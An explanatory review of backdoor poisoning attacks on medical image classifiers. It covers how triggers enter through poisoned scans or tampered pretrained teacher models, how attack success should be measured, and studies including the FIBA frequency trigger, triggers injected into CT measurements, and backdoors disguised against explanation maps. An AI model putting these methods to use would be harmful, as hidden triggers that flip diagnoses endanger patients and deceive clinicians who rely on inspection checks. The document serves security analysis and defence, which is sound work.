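# Backdoor Poisoning in Medical Imaging and the Risk from Public Pretrained Models

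## How medical image classifiers are built and how a backdoor enters them

Backdoor poisoning is an attack in which someone tampers with a machine learning model while it is being built, so that it behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer of the attacker's choosing when an input carries a particular mark, called the trigger. The hidden behaviour is the backdoor. In medical imaging the model is usually a classifier, a program that assigns an X-ray, brain scan or microscope slide to a class such as "normal" or "pneumonia". A backdoored classifier could classify thousands of scans correctly and still label a diseased lung normal when the trigger appears in a corner of the image.

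The standard backdoor attack originated outside medicine. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, trace it to BadNets, in which Gu and colleagues (2019) stamped a visible patch on a few training images and changed their labels. This gave them near-perfect control over how the model classified images with the patch, with almost no loss of accuracy on other images. Developers in medical imaging often take a public network that someone else trained on a large image collection and adapt it to a few thousand clinical images, sometimes a few hundred. An attacker can therefore tamper with either the clinical images or the public network.

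### From teacher to student

A neural network for images processes a picture through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the ones it receives, using values called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the network's answers match the labels on a set of examples. Most of the layers form the encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers. The last layer uses that list to compute a score for each class.

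A teacher model is a network that someone has trained on a large dataset and shared for others to build on. A student model is the classifier that a developer makes from it. *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. The student begins as a copy of the teacher's architecture and weights. The developer then replaces the last layer, which has outputs for the teacher's classes, with a new layer that has an output for each diagnosis. The new layer starts from random weights, so the student's answers are not useful until the developer fine-tunes it, which means training the copied network further on the developer's own images.

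The developer decides how much of the teacher this training changes. Freezing a layer means copying it from the teacher and leaving it unchanged. If the whole encoder is frozen, only the new last layer learns, and that is a very small part of the network. ResNet50, a common design, has more than 23 million weights in its encoder, while a new last layer for two diagnoses has about 4,000. *A deep learning framework for histopathological analysis of pixel-level extracellular matrix variation* compared training only the last layer with training a growing number of encoder layers as well, on the reasoning that features from everyday photographs may carry over poorly to tissue slides. *An optimized EfficientNetB7 deep learning model for lung cancer tissue pathology* trained every layer of nine networks, each of which started with a random last layer.

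The newest and largest teachers include medical foundation models, which are encoders pretrained on medical images, often together with text, and adapted to many tasks. Developers commonly adapt them by freezing nearly all the weights and training a small number of values, sometimes extra ones inserted for the purpose. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted general or medical foundation models to medical images, with a search that ran to August 2026. Full fine-tuning appeared in 16.7% of them, these parameter-efficient methods in 31.1%, partial fine-tuning in 5.0%, and mixed or staged schemes in 35.6%. The review left out ordinary networks pretrained on photographs, and it did not count studies that only trained a last layer on a frozen encoder, so its figures understate how often developers freeze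 the whole encoder. Updating every weight is clearly no longer the default for foundation models, which matters here because a frozen layer reaches the student exactly as the teacher's publisher left it.

### Why developers start from a public network

Labelled medical scans are scarce, even though more than 4.2 billion radiological examinations are performed worldwide each year. *ImageNet, RadiologyNET, or RadImageNet?* (Kršul, Vičević and colleagues, 2026), which gives that figure, reports that reliable labels remain expensive, depend on experts and run into privacy rules. *Tackling the small data problem in medical image classification with artificial intelligence* (Piffer, Ubaldi and colleagues, 2024) adds that labelling can take longer than developing the algorithm, and that clinical datasets often cover only a few dozen to a few hundred patients. A large network trained from scratch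 on so few examples tends to memorise them and then fail on new ones. The usual remedy is to start from a teacher, a network already trained on ImageNet, which is a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs of everyday things.

Kršul and colleagues measured how much pretraining helps. They trained five network designs on three medical tasks, starting from either random weights or public pretrained ones, updated all the weights during training, and repeated each run ten times. On the smallest task, which had 944 chest CT images in four classes, a compact network called MobileNetV3-Large stayed at 25% accuracy when started from random weights, no better than guessing. Started from weights pretrained on 1.9 million radiological images, the same network reached an F1 score of 0.85 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms). On a set of 6,000 brain MRI slices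 the gap was narrower, with 0.81 from random weights and 0.99 from ImageNet weights. *Sickle cell disease detection in low-resource conditions using transfer-learning and contrastive-learning* reports a similar result: networks trained from scratch reached 40–50% accuracy on new images, roughly half that of the pretrained networks.

Pretraining can improve medical image classifiers, but it does not always do so. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) cites work by Raghu and colleagues, who found that ImageNet pretraining often gives little improvement over a lightweight model trained directly on the medical data. Kršul and colleagues found that one network did worse on all three tasks with weights from RadImageNet, a radiology collection, than with random weights. ImageNet weights performed best in most of their comparisons.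 If other developers find the same, many of them have good reason to build on the same few general-purpose weight files, and a single altered file would then reach many models.

Piffer and colleagues found transfer learning, the general name for building on a teacher, in 75% of 77 classification studies. They had selected papers that declared a small dataset, and their search ended in July 2022. *Scoping the Landscape of Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Stage Classification* reports it in 12 of 18 papers. *Deep learning approaches for classification tasks in medical X-ray, MRI, and ultrasound* covers a broader sample of 80 studies, but the largest group, 36%, used networks of the researchers' own design, which normally have no teacher. In *Performance Evaluation of Deep Learning for the Detection and Segmentation*, a review of work on thyroid nodules, ten detection studies used transfer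 learning and sixteen did not mention it. Most medical classifiers probably have a teacher where labelled scans are scarce, but this is unproven elsewhere. These counts cover only published research, and the share among products in hospitals could differ.

### What counts as a backdoor

Write f for the model, x for a clean image, y for its correct label and t for the target class, the answer the attacker wants. A backdoored model satisfies two conditions at once:

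f(x) = y

f(x + trigger) = t

The plus sign is shorthand, since a trigger may replace pixels or warp the picture instead of being added to it. Neither condition has to hold for every image, so researchers report the rate at which each one holds.

Data poisoning, tampering with training data in order to change what a model learns, is the classic way to produce such a model. In the notation of Abbasi and colleagues the training set holds N images with labels, and the attacker inserts some altered pairs in which the image carries the trigger and the label reads t. The altered share of N is the poisoning rate. For the 4,509 brain MRI slices on which Kršul and colleagues trained, a poisoning rate of 1% would come to 45 images. Training then looks for weights that make the following total small, where "loss" is a number that grows as the model's answer departs from the label:

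sum over clean images of loss(f(x), y) + sum over altered images of loss(f(x + trigger), t)

The first sum shrinks as the model gets better at classifying ordinary scans, and the second shrinks as it learns to assign triggered scans to the target class. Learning one task hardly interferes with learning the other, because the trigger distinguishes the two kinds of scan and a network with millions of weights has ample capacity for both. The developer trains the model in the ordinary way, but a small part of the data is false.

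In what Abbasi and colleagues call a clean-label attack, the attacker changes only the pixels and the altered images keep plausible labels, so a radiologist who rechecked the labels would find nothing wrong. Someone who publishes a teacher model can also mix clean and altered examples beforehand, on their own computer with their own images, so every scan in the hospital's archive can be genuine.

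Backdoors differ from two related attacks: adversarial examples and poisoning that lowers overall accuracy. An adversarial example is an input that the attacker has perturbed, often invisibly, so that a clean model misclassifies it. The attacker exploits weaknesses the model already has and needs no access to its training. A backdoor is a weakness that the attacker adds, so they can choose the trigger in advance and, in the simple case, reuse it on any image. Abbasi and colleagues describe hybrids that need both a poisoned model and a perturbation computed for the particular attack. Poisoning that lowers overall accuracy, for instance by scrambling labels, breaks the first condition, f(x) = y, which a backdoor is designed to preserve. A developer who tests the model on held-out scans therefore has a fair chance of noticing this kind of poisoning.

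### Where an attacker can get in

The making of a student model offers four main openings.

- **The clinical training images.** The attacker alters scans, or scans and labels, before the developer fine-tunes on them.
- **The teacher model.** The attacker publishes a tampered network, or tampers with a published one, and waits for developers to build on it.
- **The training service.** A contractor or cloud provider that runs the fine-tuning can change the data, the weights or both.
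- **A shared add-on.** Some developers adapt an image-text model by prompt learning: they train a few input vectors for its text side and keep the rest frozen. The trained vectors make a small file that others can reuse, and the file can carry a backdoor even when the model underneath is honest.

In 2020, Wang and colleagues distinguished two types of attacker in experiments that included brain MRI. The first alters the pretrained teacher model before the student is fine-tuned from it. This attacker knows which teacher the developer used and which layers stayed frozen, but can only send queries to the finished student. The second gains access to the fine-tuning itself and can also change the student's structure and weights. Neither has the original training data, which Wang and colleagues considered realistic for medicine because well-labelled clinical data are hard to obtain. Abbasi and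 colleagues add a route that doesn't involve building the model, in which the attacker flips single bits in the memory of the machine that runs it.

Whichever way the attacker plants the backdoor, it affects only patients whose scans carry the trigger. Once the model is in service, the attacker must also insert the trigger into a particular scan somewhere between the patient and the classifier, which may require a different kind of access from planting the backdoor. Whether anyone could realistically get either kind of access is a separate question from whether the attack works once they have both.

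### Measuring a backdoor

Researchers mainly report two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class. Studies differ on whether attack success rate should count images whose true class is the target class. The formula in Abbasi and colleagues' survey uses the whole test set, so it includes them.

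A test set might contain 270 normal and 270 diseased images, with "normal" as the target class and the trigger added to all 540. This size is typical, since *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) found a median of 500 test images among classification papers at MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image computing. A perfectly accurate model that is unaffected by the trigger still classifies the 270 normal images as normal, so the formula gives the attack a 50% success rate. The result is about the same for a less accurate model that is also unaffected. If it misclassifies a tenth of each class, it labels 243 normal and 27 diseased images as normal, which is 270 again.

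The relevant measure is the flip rate, the share of test images from other classes whose prediction changes to the target class when the trigger is added. The conversion below assumes that the 270 normal images were already in the target class and stayed there.

| Attack success rate, all 540 images counted | Images in the target class | Diseased images flipped | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 270 | 0 of 270 | 0% |
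| 75% | 405 | 135 of 270 | 50% |
| 95% | 513 | 243 of 270 | 90% |
| 100% | 540 | 270 of 270 | 100% |

An attack with a reported rate of 95% is therefore still strong, but one with a reported rate of 75% fails half the time. In general, if the target class makes up a share p of the test set and the reported rate is A, the flip rate is (A − p) / (1 − p), again assuming that the model still classifies target-class images correctly.

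Unbalanced test sets make the distortion worse. FracAtlas, a public set of limb X-rays that Kršul and colleagues used, has 3,366 images without a fracture and 717 with one. If an attacker chose "no fracture" as the target class and counted every image, a model with no backdoor would score 82%, and a reported score of 95% would correspond to a flip rate of about 72%.

Leaving out the target class removes most of the problem, but the attack success rate still counts diseased scans that the model called normal before anyone added a trigger. Suppose the model already made this mistake on 27 of 270 diseased scans. If it calls 243 of them normal with the trigger on, including those 27, the attack success rate is 90%, but the attack changed only 216 predictions, a flip rate of 80%. Small test sets also make these rates noisy. A quarter of the test sets in the MICCAI sample had 98 images or fewer,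 and with 49 diseased scans, one flip moves the rate by about two percentage points.

Clean accuracy cannot reveal a backdoor because it depends only on how the model classifies images without the trigger. Two models that classify every clean image the same way have the same clean accuracy, even if they classify triggered images differently. The attacker trains the backdoored model to match a clean model on clean images. A larger test set does not help if none of its images carries the trigger.

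A backdoor may slightly reduce a model's accuracy, but to notice the drop, the developer would need to know how a clean version of the same model would have scored, and usually there isn't one. Ordinary design choices also affect the score. On FracAtlas, the five ImageNet-pretrained architectures that Kršul and colleagues tested had F1 scores from 0.927 to 0.947, so a drop of 0.005 would look like the effect of choosing a different architecture.

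Testing can even favor a backdoored model over a clean one. Developers often split one dataset into a training part and a test part. If the attacker altered images and labels before the split, some triggered images with false labels also end up in the test part. On those images, the test marks the backdoored model correct for giving the false label and marks a clean model wrong for giving the true one.

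## Experiments that poison medical training images

The simplest medical backdoor experiments apply the BadNets recipe, a visible patch and a changed label, to public collections of scans. The early experiments date from about 2020, and *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) calls medical-imaging backdoors an established research area. Later studies mostly kept the recipe but changed the trigger so that it was harder to see or worked on tasks other than classification.

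### Small squares on chest X-rays

In *Explainability Matters* (2021), Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues used a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Each image has a yes-or-no label for each of 14 diseases, and a patient can have several at once. They put a tiny square of black pixels on 40% of the training images and changed those images' labels to mark the target disease as present and the other 13 as absent. A working trigger therefore adds a false finding and erases the real ones. They then trained a DenseNet-121, a common network design, four times from different random starts.

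A square of three by three pixels gave an attack success rate of 0.999. Nwadike and colleagues calculated this rate only on images whose true labels lacked the target disease, and they counted a success when the model gave that disease a probability of at least 0.6. For clean images, they reported AUROC rather than accuracy. AUROC is roughly the chance that the model scores a case with a disease above a case without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The backdoored model reached 0.851 and a clean control 0.846, so the backdoor did not measurably reduce performance on clean images.

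These results look stronger than they are, because each figure is the best value from any point in training. The control on clean data also had a "success rate" of 0.57 at its best point, with a wide spread between runs, so the target disease often got a high probability without a backdoor. The comparison at a stricter threshold of 0.9 is more convincing, because the control scored 0.27 and the backdoored model scored 0.998.

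Nwadike and colleagues also report that a single black pixel can work as a trigger, with a best success rate of 1.000, but another of their measures makes this doubtful. They scored how well the model's answers on triggered images matched the true labels, which a working backdoor should prevent. With the one-pixel trigger, this score rose as high as 0.824 during training, equal to the same model's best score on clean images, so the trigger was probably doing nothing at that point. With the three-by-three square, the score never exceeded 0.704. Whether a one-pixel backdoor works therefore depends on when the developer stops training, which the attacker in this experiment does not control.

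The position of the square made little difference. When Nwadike and colleagues placed it at random instead of in the centre, the success rate at the 0.6 threshold stayed above 0.96 on average, even at the worst point in training. When they mixed triggered images into the clean test set, the AUROC was still 0.852 with one triggered image in a thousand and fell to 0.761 with one in ten. A hospital would therefore not detect rare use of the trigger from its overall performance figures.

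Matsuo and Takemoto (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks to Deep Neural Network-Based System for COVID-19 Detection*, attacked COVID-Net, an open-source network that classifies chest X-rays as normal, COVID-19 or other pneumonia. They split its image collection in half. In the first half, they added a small bright square near the lower right corner of 698 of the 6,978 training images (10%), then fine-tuned the published network on that half. They then fine-tuned the backdoored network on the second half, which they left unaltered, to imitate a developer who downloads the model and adapts it.

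The attack was run once for each target class. Each test set had 50 images per class, and the success rate counted all 150, including the 50 already in the target class, so a model that ignored the trigger would score about 33%. The last column below corrects for this, assuming that the model still assigned those 50 images to the target class.

| Target class | Clean accuracy, backdoored model | Attack success, backdoored model | Clean accuracy after clean fine-tuning | Attack success after clean fine-tuning | Estimated flip rate after clean fine-tuning |
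|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 88.7% | 99.3% | 91.3% | 80.7% | 71% |
| Pneumonia | 78.7% | 99.3% | 96.0% | 60.0% | 40% |
| COVID-19 | 87.3% | 100.0% | 90.7% | 73.3% | 60% |

The backdoor lowered COVID-Net's accuracy from 94.3% to 78.7%. Matsuo and Takemoto describe this loss as slight, but it is large enough that a developer who knew the published figure could notice it. With pneumonia as the target, the backdoored model also began to call some untriggered COVID-19 images pneumonia. It made 32 mistakes on the 150 clean images. If all 32 were images wrongly called pneumonia, the trigger changed as few as 67 of the 100 predictions it was meant to change, despite the 99.3% in the table.

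Fine-tuning on genuine images brought the accuracy back to between 91% and 96% and left part of the backdoor in place. The second developer would thus see a good model, although the first model had shown a warning sign. Matsuo and Takemoto also tried a backdoor that sends each triggered image to some wrong class instead of a fixed one. It worked on 86.7% of images at first and on about 10% after fine-tuning. (Their table has 86.7% success and 11.3% accuracy for the fine-tuned model, but their text gives the 10%, so the two entries are probably swapped.)

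A more recent master's thesis suggests that this kind of attack depends on how much of the pretrained network is retrained. Coduri (2025), in *Evaluating Backdoor Attacks Over Centralized and Distributed Medical Image Processing*, poisoned 10% of a training set of brain-tumour MRI scans and adapted two pretrained networks to it. When he fine-tuned every layer, the attack success rate was 99.89% for VGG-16, an older and larger design, and 98.90% for MobileNetV2, a compact one. When he trained only the final classifier, the rate fell to 9.27% for VGG-16 and 30.68% for MobileNetV2. A frozen encoder cannot learn to detect a new trigger, so the classifier can use only the traces of it that the existing features carry. Freezing the encoder therefore gives some protection against poisoned clinical images, but not against a backdoor already in the pretrained model.

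### Triggers that have to pass a reader's eye

A black or white square on a scan is visible to anyone who looks for it. Researchers have tried several ways to hide the trigger:

- **Blending** lays a second picture over the whole scan at low opacity.
- **Warping** adds nothing to the scan and bends it slightly, in the same way each time.
- **Frequency triggers** change the strength of broad patterns of light and dark across the image.
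- **Learned noise** is a faint pattern that the attacker computes with the help of a neural network.

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *FIBA*, compared the first three triggers with a plain white patch on the same data. FIBA, short for frequency-injection based backdoor attack, is their own frequency trigger. They used 25,331 close-up photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes and trained a ResNet50. They added the trigger to 10% of the training images and chose actinic keratosis, a precancerous skin change, as the target class. All four triggers succeeded on more than 99% of test images, and accuracy on clean images stayed between 85.3% and 86.1%, against 86.2% for a model trained without poisoned images. Whether the count includes images of the target class makes little difference at such high success rates.

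For ordinary classification, then, an attacker can choose a trigger that is hard to notice with almost no loss in success rate. The evidence that these triggers are hard to notice is weaker. Feng and colleagues show example images next to maps of the differences, and the FIBA images look closest to the originals. They did not ask dermatologists or radiologists to pick out the altered images. A faint pattern that looks natural to a computer scientist might seem odd to a specialist, who might also mistake a tiny white patch for a speck or a reflection.

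Learned noise can be fainter still, but the attacker needs a model to compute it. In an appendix, Feng and colleagues tested a method in which a second network generates a different invisible trigger for each image. It reached 99.3% success on the skin images and 84.4% clean accuracy. The attacker can also optimise the noise for other purposes, such as helping the backdoor survive later fine-tuning. *BAPLe++* (2026), an attack on prompt learning, uses a learned pattern that changes no pixel by more than about 3% of the brightness range, but it also puts a visible patch in the corner of every triggered image. It was tested on six medical datasets at a poisoning rate of 5%.

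### How FIBA changes a scan and leaves the anatomy in place

FIBA relies on the Fourier transform, a calculation that rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns. Low-frequency waves are broad and vary slowly across the picture, while high-frequency waves are fine and vary quickly. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its light and dark bands fall. The attacker also needs a trigger image, and Feng and colleagues used an everyday photograph unrelated to medicine. The procedure has four steps.

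1. Transform the scan x and the trigger image t, which gives the amplitudes A(x) and A(t) and the phase P(x) of the scan.
2. For the low frequencies only, mix the two amplitudes:

   A(new) = (1 − α) · A(x) + α · A(t)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the trigger image is mixed in. For all other frequencies, A(new) = A(x).
3. The phase P(x) stays unchanged.
4. The inverse transform of A(new) and P(x) gives the triggered scan.

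The attack preserves anatomy because it leaves phase unchanged. An edge in an image forms where the bands of many waves line up, and phase determines where that happens, so the border of a tumour or a kidney stays on the same pixels. Fine detail also stays because the attacker does not alter the high-frequency amplitudes. The attack changes the strength of the broad light and dark areas, a little like a change of exposure. A person tends to overlook this, but a network can learn it as a sign of the target class because every triggered scan has the same kind of change.

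Feng and colleagues raised the attack's success rate on kidney CT scans from 59% to 78% by mixing in more of the trigger image, but abnormal shading appeared in the scans beyond a certain mixing strength.

A second difficulty is that the trigger is not very specific. Everyday photographs have fairly similar low-frequency amplitudes, and when Feng and colleagues replaced the chosen photograph with others, the backdoor still responded in 83% of cases, which could lead someone to discover it. They reduced this to 7% by adding training images that were mixed with other photographs but correctly labelled. They state a poisoning rate of 10% for the skin task, but this leaves out another 10% of images altered for the fix, so the attacker altered a fifth of the training images in all.

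### Tasks that label every pixel

Many medical systems do more than classify images by disease. A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, for example to outline a tumour before surgery, and a detection model draws boxes around objects. To attack either kind of model, an attacker has to change its output for one part of the image while keeping the rest plausible.

Feng and colleagues tested the same four triggers on segmentation and detection. For segmentation, they used CT scans from 210 kidney patients and trained the model to label tumour pixels as healthy kidney when the trigger was present. For detection, they used 2,147 frames of endoscopy video, and the trigger was meant to make the model report image artefacts as surgical instruments. The stated poisoning rates were 30% for segmentation and 20% for detection, but the extra images used for FIBA raised the altered shares to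 60% and 40%. Success was measured per pixel for segmentation and per box for detection.

| Trigger | Skin lesions, images | Kidney tumours, pixels | Endoscopy artefacts, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | 99.9% | 59.0% | 10.5% |
| Blended image | 99.9% | 67.6% | 16.3% |
| Warping | 99.4% | 21.7% | 10.6% |
| Frequency (FIBA) | 99.5% | 71.4% | 16.6% |

The warping trigger worked on images of skin lesions but nearly failed on kidney scans. Adding it to test scans lowered the overlap between the model's tumour outline and the true one only from 53% to 50%, while FIBA's trigger lowered it from 55% to 21%. Feng and colleagues' explanation is that warping moves tissue from one pixel to another, so the model trains on pixels that no longer match their labels.

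They argue that FIBA does better than the patch and the blended image because it preserves what each pixel shows. The results do not settle this, since FIBA leads blending by about four percentage points on kidneys, but each figure varied by five or six points between the three rounds. Blending also leaves every structure in place, so the results clearly show only that a trigger for segmentation must not move the anatomy. The success rates also have no baseline from a clean model. Such a model must label some tumour pixels as kidney without any trigger, so the attack changed a smaller share of pixels than the table suggests.

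On endoscopy, no trigger succeeded on more than 17% of boxes. The clean model was already poor at finding these artefacts, scoring 19 out of 100 on the usual detection measure, which may explain the result better than any property of the triggers. Either way, Feng and colleagues lack good evidence that FIBA works for detection.

Outside medicine, *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) found that triggers borrowed from image classification do not reliably work on segmentation, and argues that attackers need methods designed for the task. For medical segmentation, *StealthMark* (2026) cites a recent study that found these models highly vulnerable. *StealthMark* itself uses a backdoor to prove ownership. A model's owner plants the backdoor as a hidden mark, and can later show that a copy is theirs by how it responds to the trigger.

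### Tampering with the data behind the image

A trigger also has to survive any processing the image goes through after the attacker inserts it. Feng and colleagues randomly flipped and rotated the skin images they trained on, and all four triggers still worked. Shrinking an image could do more damage to small triggers. A hospital X-ray can be thousands of pixels across and a classifier may take only a few hundred, so a single dark pixel added before resizing would probably disappear into its neighbours.

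CT scans are the most demanding case because the scanner measures how much X-ray energy passes through the body from many angles, and a program reconstructs the image from these measurements. Every part of the image depends on readings from many angles, so a neat square in the measurements does not appear as a neat square in the image, and it can spoil the whole picture.

In *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System* (MICCAI 2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues put the trigger into the raw measurements from which scans are reconstructed. Their attacker has access to the scanner or to the connection that carries its data. They first train a normal classifier, then calculate which parts of the data matter most for the reconstruction and which matter most for the diagnosis. They use both results to compute a single pattern that should influence the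 classifier but barely change the image. Finally, they add this pattern to some of the measurements and train the classifier on the reconstructed scans.

The test used VGG to classify chest CT scans from 104 patients with COVID-19 and 56 without. In the table, image similarity has a maximum of 1, meaning the reconstructed scan is identical to the original.

| Trigger in the measured data | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Image similarity |
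|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 99.8% | – | – |
| Patch | 99.5% | 98.1% | 0.62 |
| Frequency trigger taken from a reconstructed image | 99.3% | 99.6% | 0.96 |
| Frequency trigger taken from measured data | 99.7% | 92.1% | 0.98 |
| Learned pattern, image quality ignored | 99.8% | 100.0% | 0.05 |
| Learned pattern, image quality protected | 99.2% | 98.4% | 0.98 |

Where the trigger is inserted matters. The patch worked almost every time, but it damaged the scan so badly that a radiologist would probably reject it. The learned pattern kept the scan nearly intact. It was only a modest improvement over the older frequency trigger, though, because one version of that trigger succeeded slightly more often with an image similarity only 0.02 lower.

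The learned pattern also has to reach a minimum strength. The attack succeeded in 2.7% of cases at the weakest setting Yang and colleagues tried, and in 97.9% at three times that strength. The 2.7% figure suggests that they left images of the target class out of the count, so their success rates should be close to flip rates.

The experiment provides limited evidence about hospitals. Yang and colleagues divided the data by image rather than by patient, so slices from one person's chest could appear in both the training and test sets, which may have raised the clean accuracy of 99.8% considerably. They also report no poisoning rate. They describe their assumptions as milder than those of earlier work because the attacker needs no access to the classifier once it is in use, but the classifier learns the trigger only if someone has trained it on altered scans with the target label. A compromised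 scanner could supply altered measurements, but in a hospital the diagnosis used as the label usually comes from somewhere else.

### Triggers that look like ordinary objects

X-rays often show a letter that marks the left or right side of the body. Dermatologists photograph skin lesions next to a ruler, and chest images of very ill patients show electrodes and tubes. An attacker who used such an object as the trigger would not need to hide it, and might place it on the patient without tampering with any software. The medical attacks described above whose trigger designs are known all use artificial patterns instead.

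Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, point out that some incidental features already present in medical images could serve as backdoor triggers. These features occur more often with one diagnosis than another, and models accidentally learn to rely on them. An attacker would only have to strengthen such a link. Baniecki and Biecek did not test this, and used small artificial patches in their experiments on medical images.

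Triggers that look like a natural part of the image have been tested outside medicine. *Natural Occlusion-Based Backdoor Attacks* used objects that naturally cover part of a person as triggers against pedestrian detectors, and mentions earlier attacks on face recognition that used a pair of glasses. *ConSeg* (2025) used triggers that fit the scene to attack segmentation models. These results make a medical version plausible. A common object, such as a ruler or a side marker, would cause problems for the attacker because it also appears on many genuine scans. Correctly labeled scans with the object would teach the model to ignore it, and if the backdoor formed anyway, it would activate on patients the attacker never chose. A rare object, or an ordinary one in an unusual position, would suit the attacker better.

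### Whether explanation maps expose the trigger

Hospitals and researchers often use explanation maps to check why a model made a prediction. Grad-CAM, the most common method in these studies, colours the regions of an image that contributed most to the prediction. If a model classifies a lung as diseased because of a black square, the map should highlight the square.

Nwadike and colleagues concluded in 2021 that Grad-CAM maps can help radiologists question a prediction. They computed the maps for one chest X-ray, with and without the trigger, at three points in training. Without the trigger, the map centred on the lungs. With it, the highlighted area moved towards the breastbone, where the square trigger was. Maps from a middle layer of the network located the trigger more precisely than maps from the last layer. Their published evidence is this one image, and they note that they did not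 examine a trigger placed where a doctor would expect to find disease.

Later work confirms that explanation maps can expose visible triggers. Coduri found Grad-CAM useful on brain MRI because it showed when the model relied on regions with no medical meaning. Feng and colleagues found that it also revealed the blended and warped triggers on their example images, but not FIBA's. FIBA's frequency trigger is spread across the whole scan, so there is no suspicious spot to highlight, and the maps resembled those of a clean model. Matsuo and Takemoto had already doubted in 2021 that explanation maps would be a reliable defence. They warned that an attacker could train a model to produce misleading maps, and they cited earlier work in which warped triggers escaped such checks, contrary to what Feng and colleagues found.

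*Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) demonstrated a backdoor that controls both the prediction and the explanation, so that a triggered image gets a false answer and an explanation map chosen by the attacker. The tests used small everyday photographs and traffic signs, according to the survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023). The survey distinguishes two forms of the attack. A disguising attack shows the explanation that the clean image would have received, while a red herring shows a different explanation to draw attention away from the real cause.

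Baniecki and Biecek applied both forms to medical images, using PIP-Net, a type of network that is supposed to be harder to fool. PIP-Net learns a set of prototypes, which are small visual patterns. It checks which of them occur in an image and adds up the points that each one contributes to each diagnosis. A doctor can look at the patches that contributed points. Because this explanation is part of the calculation and needs no separate method, people tend to trust it more than a map added afterwards.

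The researchers trained PIP-Nets to tell malignant from benign skin lesions and abnormal from normal bone X-rays, using three encoders that others had pretrained on ImageNet. The trigger was one of four small patches placed in a random corner of the image, and it was meant to reverse the diagnosis in either direction. During the attack, they paired each training image with a triggered copy that had the opposite label, so half of the images the network learned from were altered. To disguise the attack, they also trained the network to keep the internal features of each triggered copy close to those the original model computed for the untouched image. The trigger then changes the diagnosis, while the patches the network displays as its explanation stay nearly the same.

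The disguised attack changed the prediction for 82% to 91% of triggered skin images and 75% to 84% of triggered bone X-rays, depending on the encoder. The red herring changed more, with 89% to 97% of skin images and 78% to 96% of X-rays. Baniecki and Biecek summarize this as a success rate of about 85%, which is comparable to a flip rate because they counted changed predictions. In the disguised attack, clean accuracy fell by 0.1 to 5.3 percentage points. ConvNeXt, the most modern of the three encoders, was the easiest to attack on both datasets and lost the least accuracy.

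The disguise was good but not complete. Adding the trigger increased the distance from the original explanation by a factor of about 1.3 on average, compared with 26 for the red herring. In some failed cases, the patches still pointed to the trigger, usually when it was in one particular corner or had one particular design of the four. Browsing the network's whole set of prototypes did not reveal the trigger, because the images used to illustrate them contained no triggers. Baniecki and Biecek suggest that networks that first predict named medical findings and then derive the diagnosis from them would be harder to fool this way, but they did not test the idea.

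Much of the disagreement between these studies arises because they assume attackers with different powers. Nwadike and colleagues assume the attacker can only add altered images to the training set, while Baniecki and Biecek assume the attacker controls training and can build the disguise into the training objective. In Baniecki and Biecek's example of an attack on PIP-Net without the disguise, a prototype highlighted the trigger, much as Nwadike and colleagues would have predicted. An explanation map is therefore a reasonable check on a model that a hospital has trained on data of uncertain origin, provided the trigger occupies a particular spot, but it is much weaker evidence about a model that someone else trained.

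## Why a backdoor in a teacher model can outlast fine-tuning

Freezing the encoder gave Coduri's brain MRI classifiers some protection against poisoned clinical images. But if the attacker has tampered with the teacher instead, freezing helps the attacker, because fine-tuning the student doesn't change the layers the attacker altered.

To see why, split the student into two parts. Let f now stand for the encoder alone and g for the layers after it, so that the student's answer to an image x is g(f(x)). The developer copies f from the teacher, freezes it and trains only g. Suppose the attacker has altered f so that a diseased scan with the trigger produces the same internal values as a normal scan:

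f(diseased scan + trigger) = f(normal scan)

It follows that

g(f(diseased scan + trigger)) = g(f(normal scan))

for any g at all. The later layers receive only the numbers that f passes on, and here the two lists of numbers are identical. No amount of training on genuine images can teach g to separate the two scans. Good training even helps the attacker, since a student that recognises normal scans more reliably will also call the triggered scan normal more reliably.

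In practice an attacker can only make the two lists of values similar. The later layers could still separate the scans if they magnified the remaining difference enough to push one across the boundary between classes, but a developer whose training set contains no triggered scans has no reason to train the layers to do this. Two other conditions matter more. The developer must freeze every layer up to the point where the lists are similar, and the student model must include the target class among its outputs.

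### From American to Swedish traffic signs

In *BadNets* (2017), which introduced the standard patch attack, Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives a change of task. They trained a network on US traffic signs and gave it a backdoor that made it misread nearly 99% of signs with a small patch. Then, as an unsuspecting developer might, they kept the convolutional layers, which extract visual features, and trained the three final layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs. For comparison, they did the same with a US network without a backdoor.

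| Swedish student built from | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |

The backdoored student was slightly more accurate on clean signs, so it would have scored higher on an ordinary accuracy test. The trigger reduced its accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the student without the backdoor. Gu and colleagues also examined individual neurons, the units of a layer that each compute one number. In the last frozen layer of the US network, they found groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present, and the same neurons became active in the Swedish network.

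The backdoor had nevertheless become much weaker, probably because the frozen layers detected the patch without making the sign resemble any particular Swedish class. The patch neurons were inactive on clean signs, so the new final layers never learned a response to them, and their effect on the answer was largely arbitrary. This fits the damage that *BadNets* reports, which is lost accuracy rather than a wrong answer chosen by the attacker.

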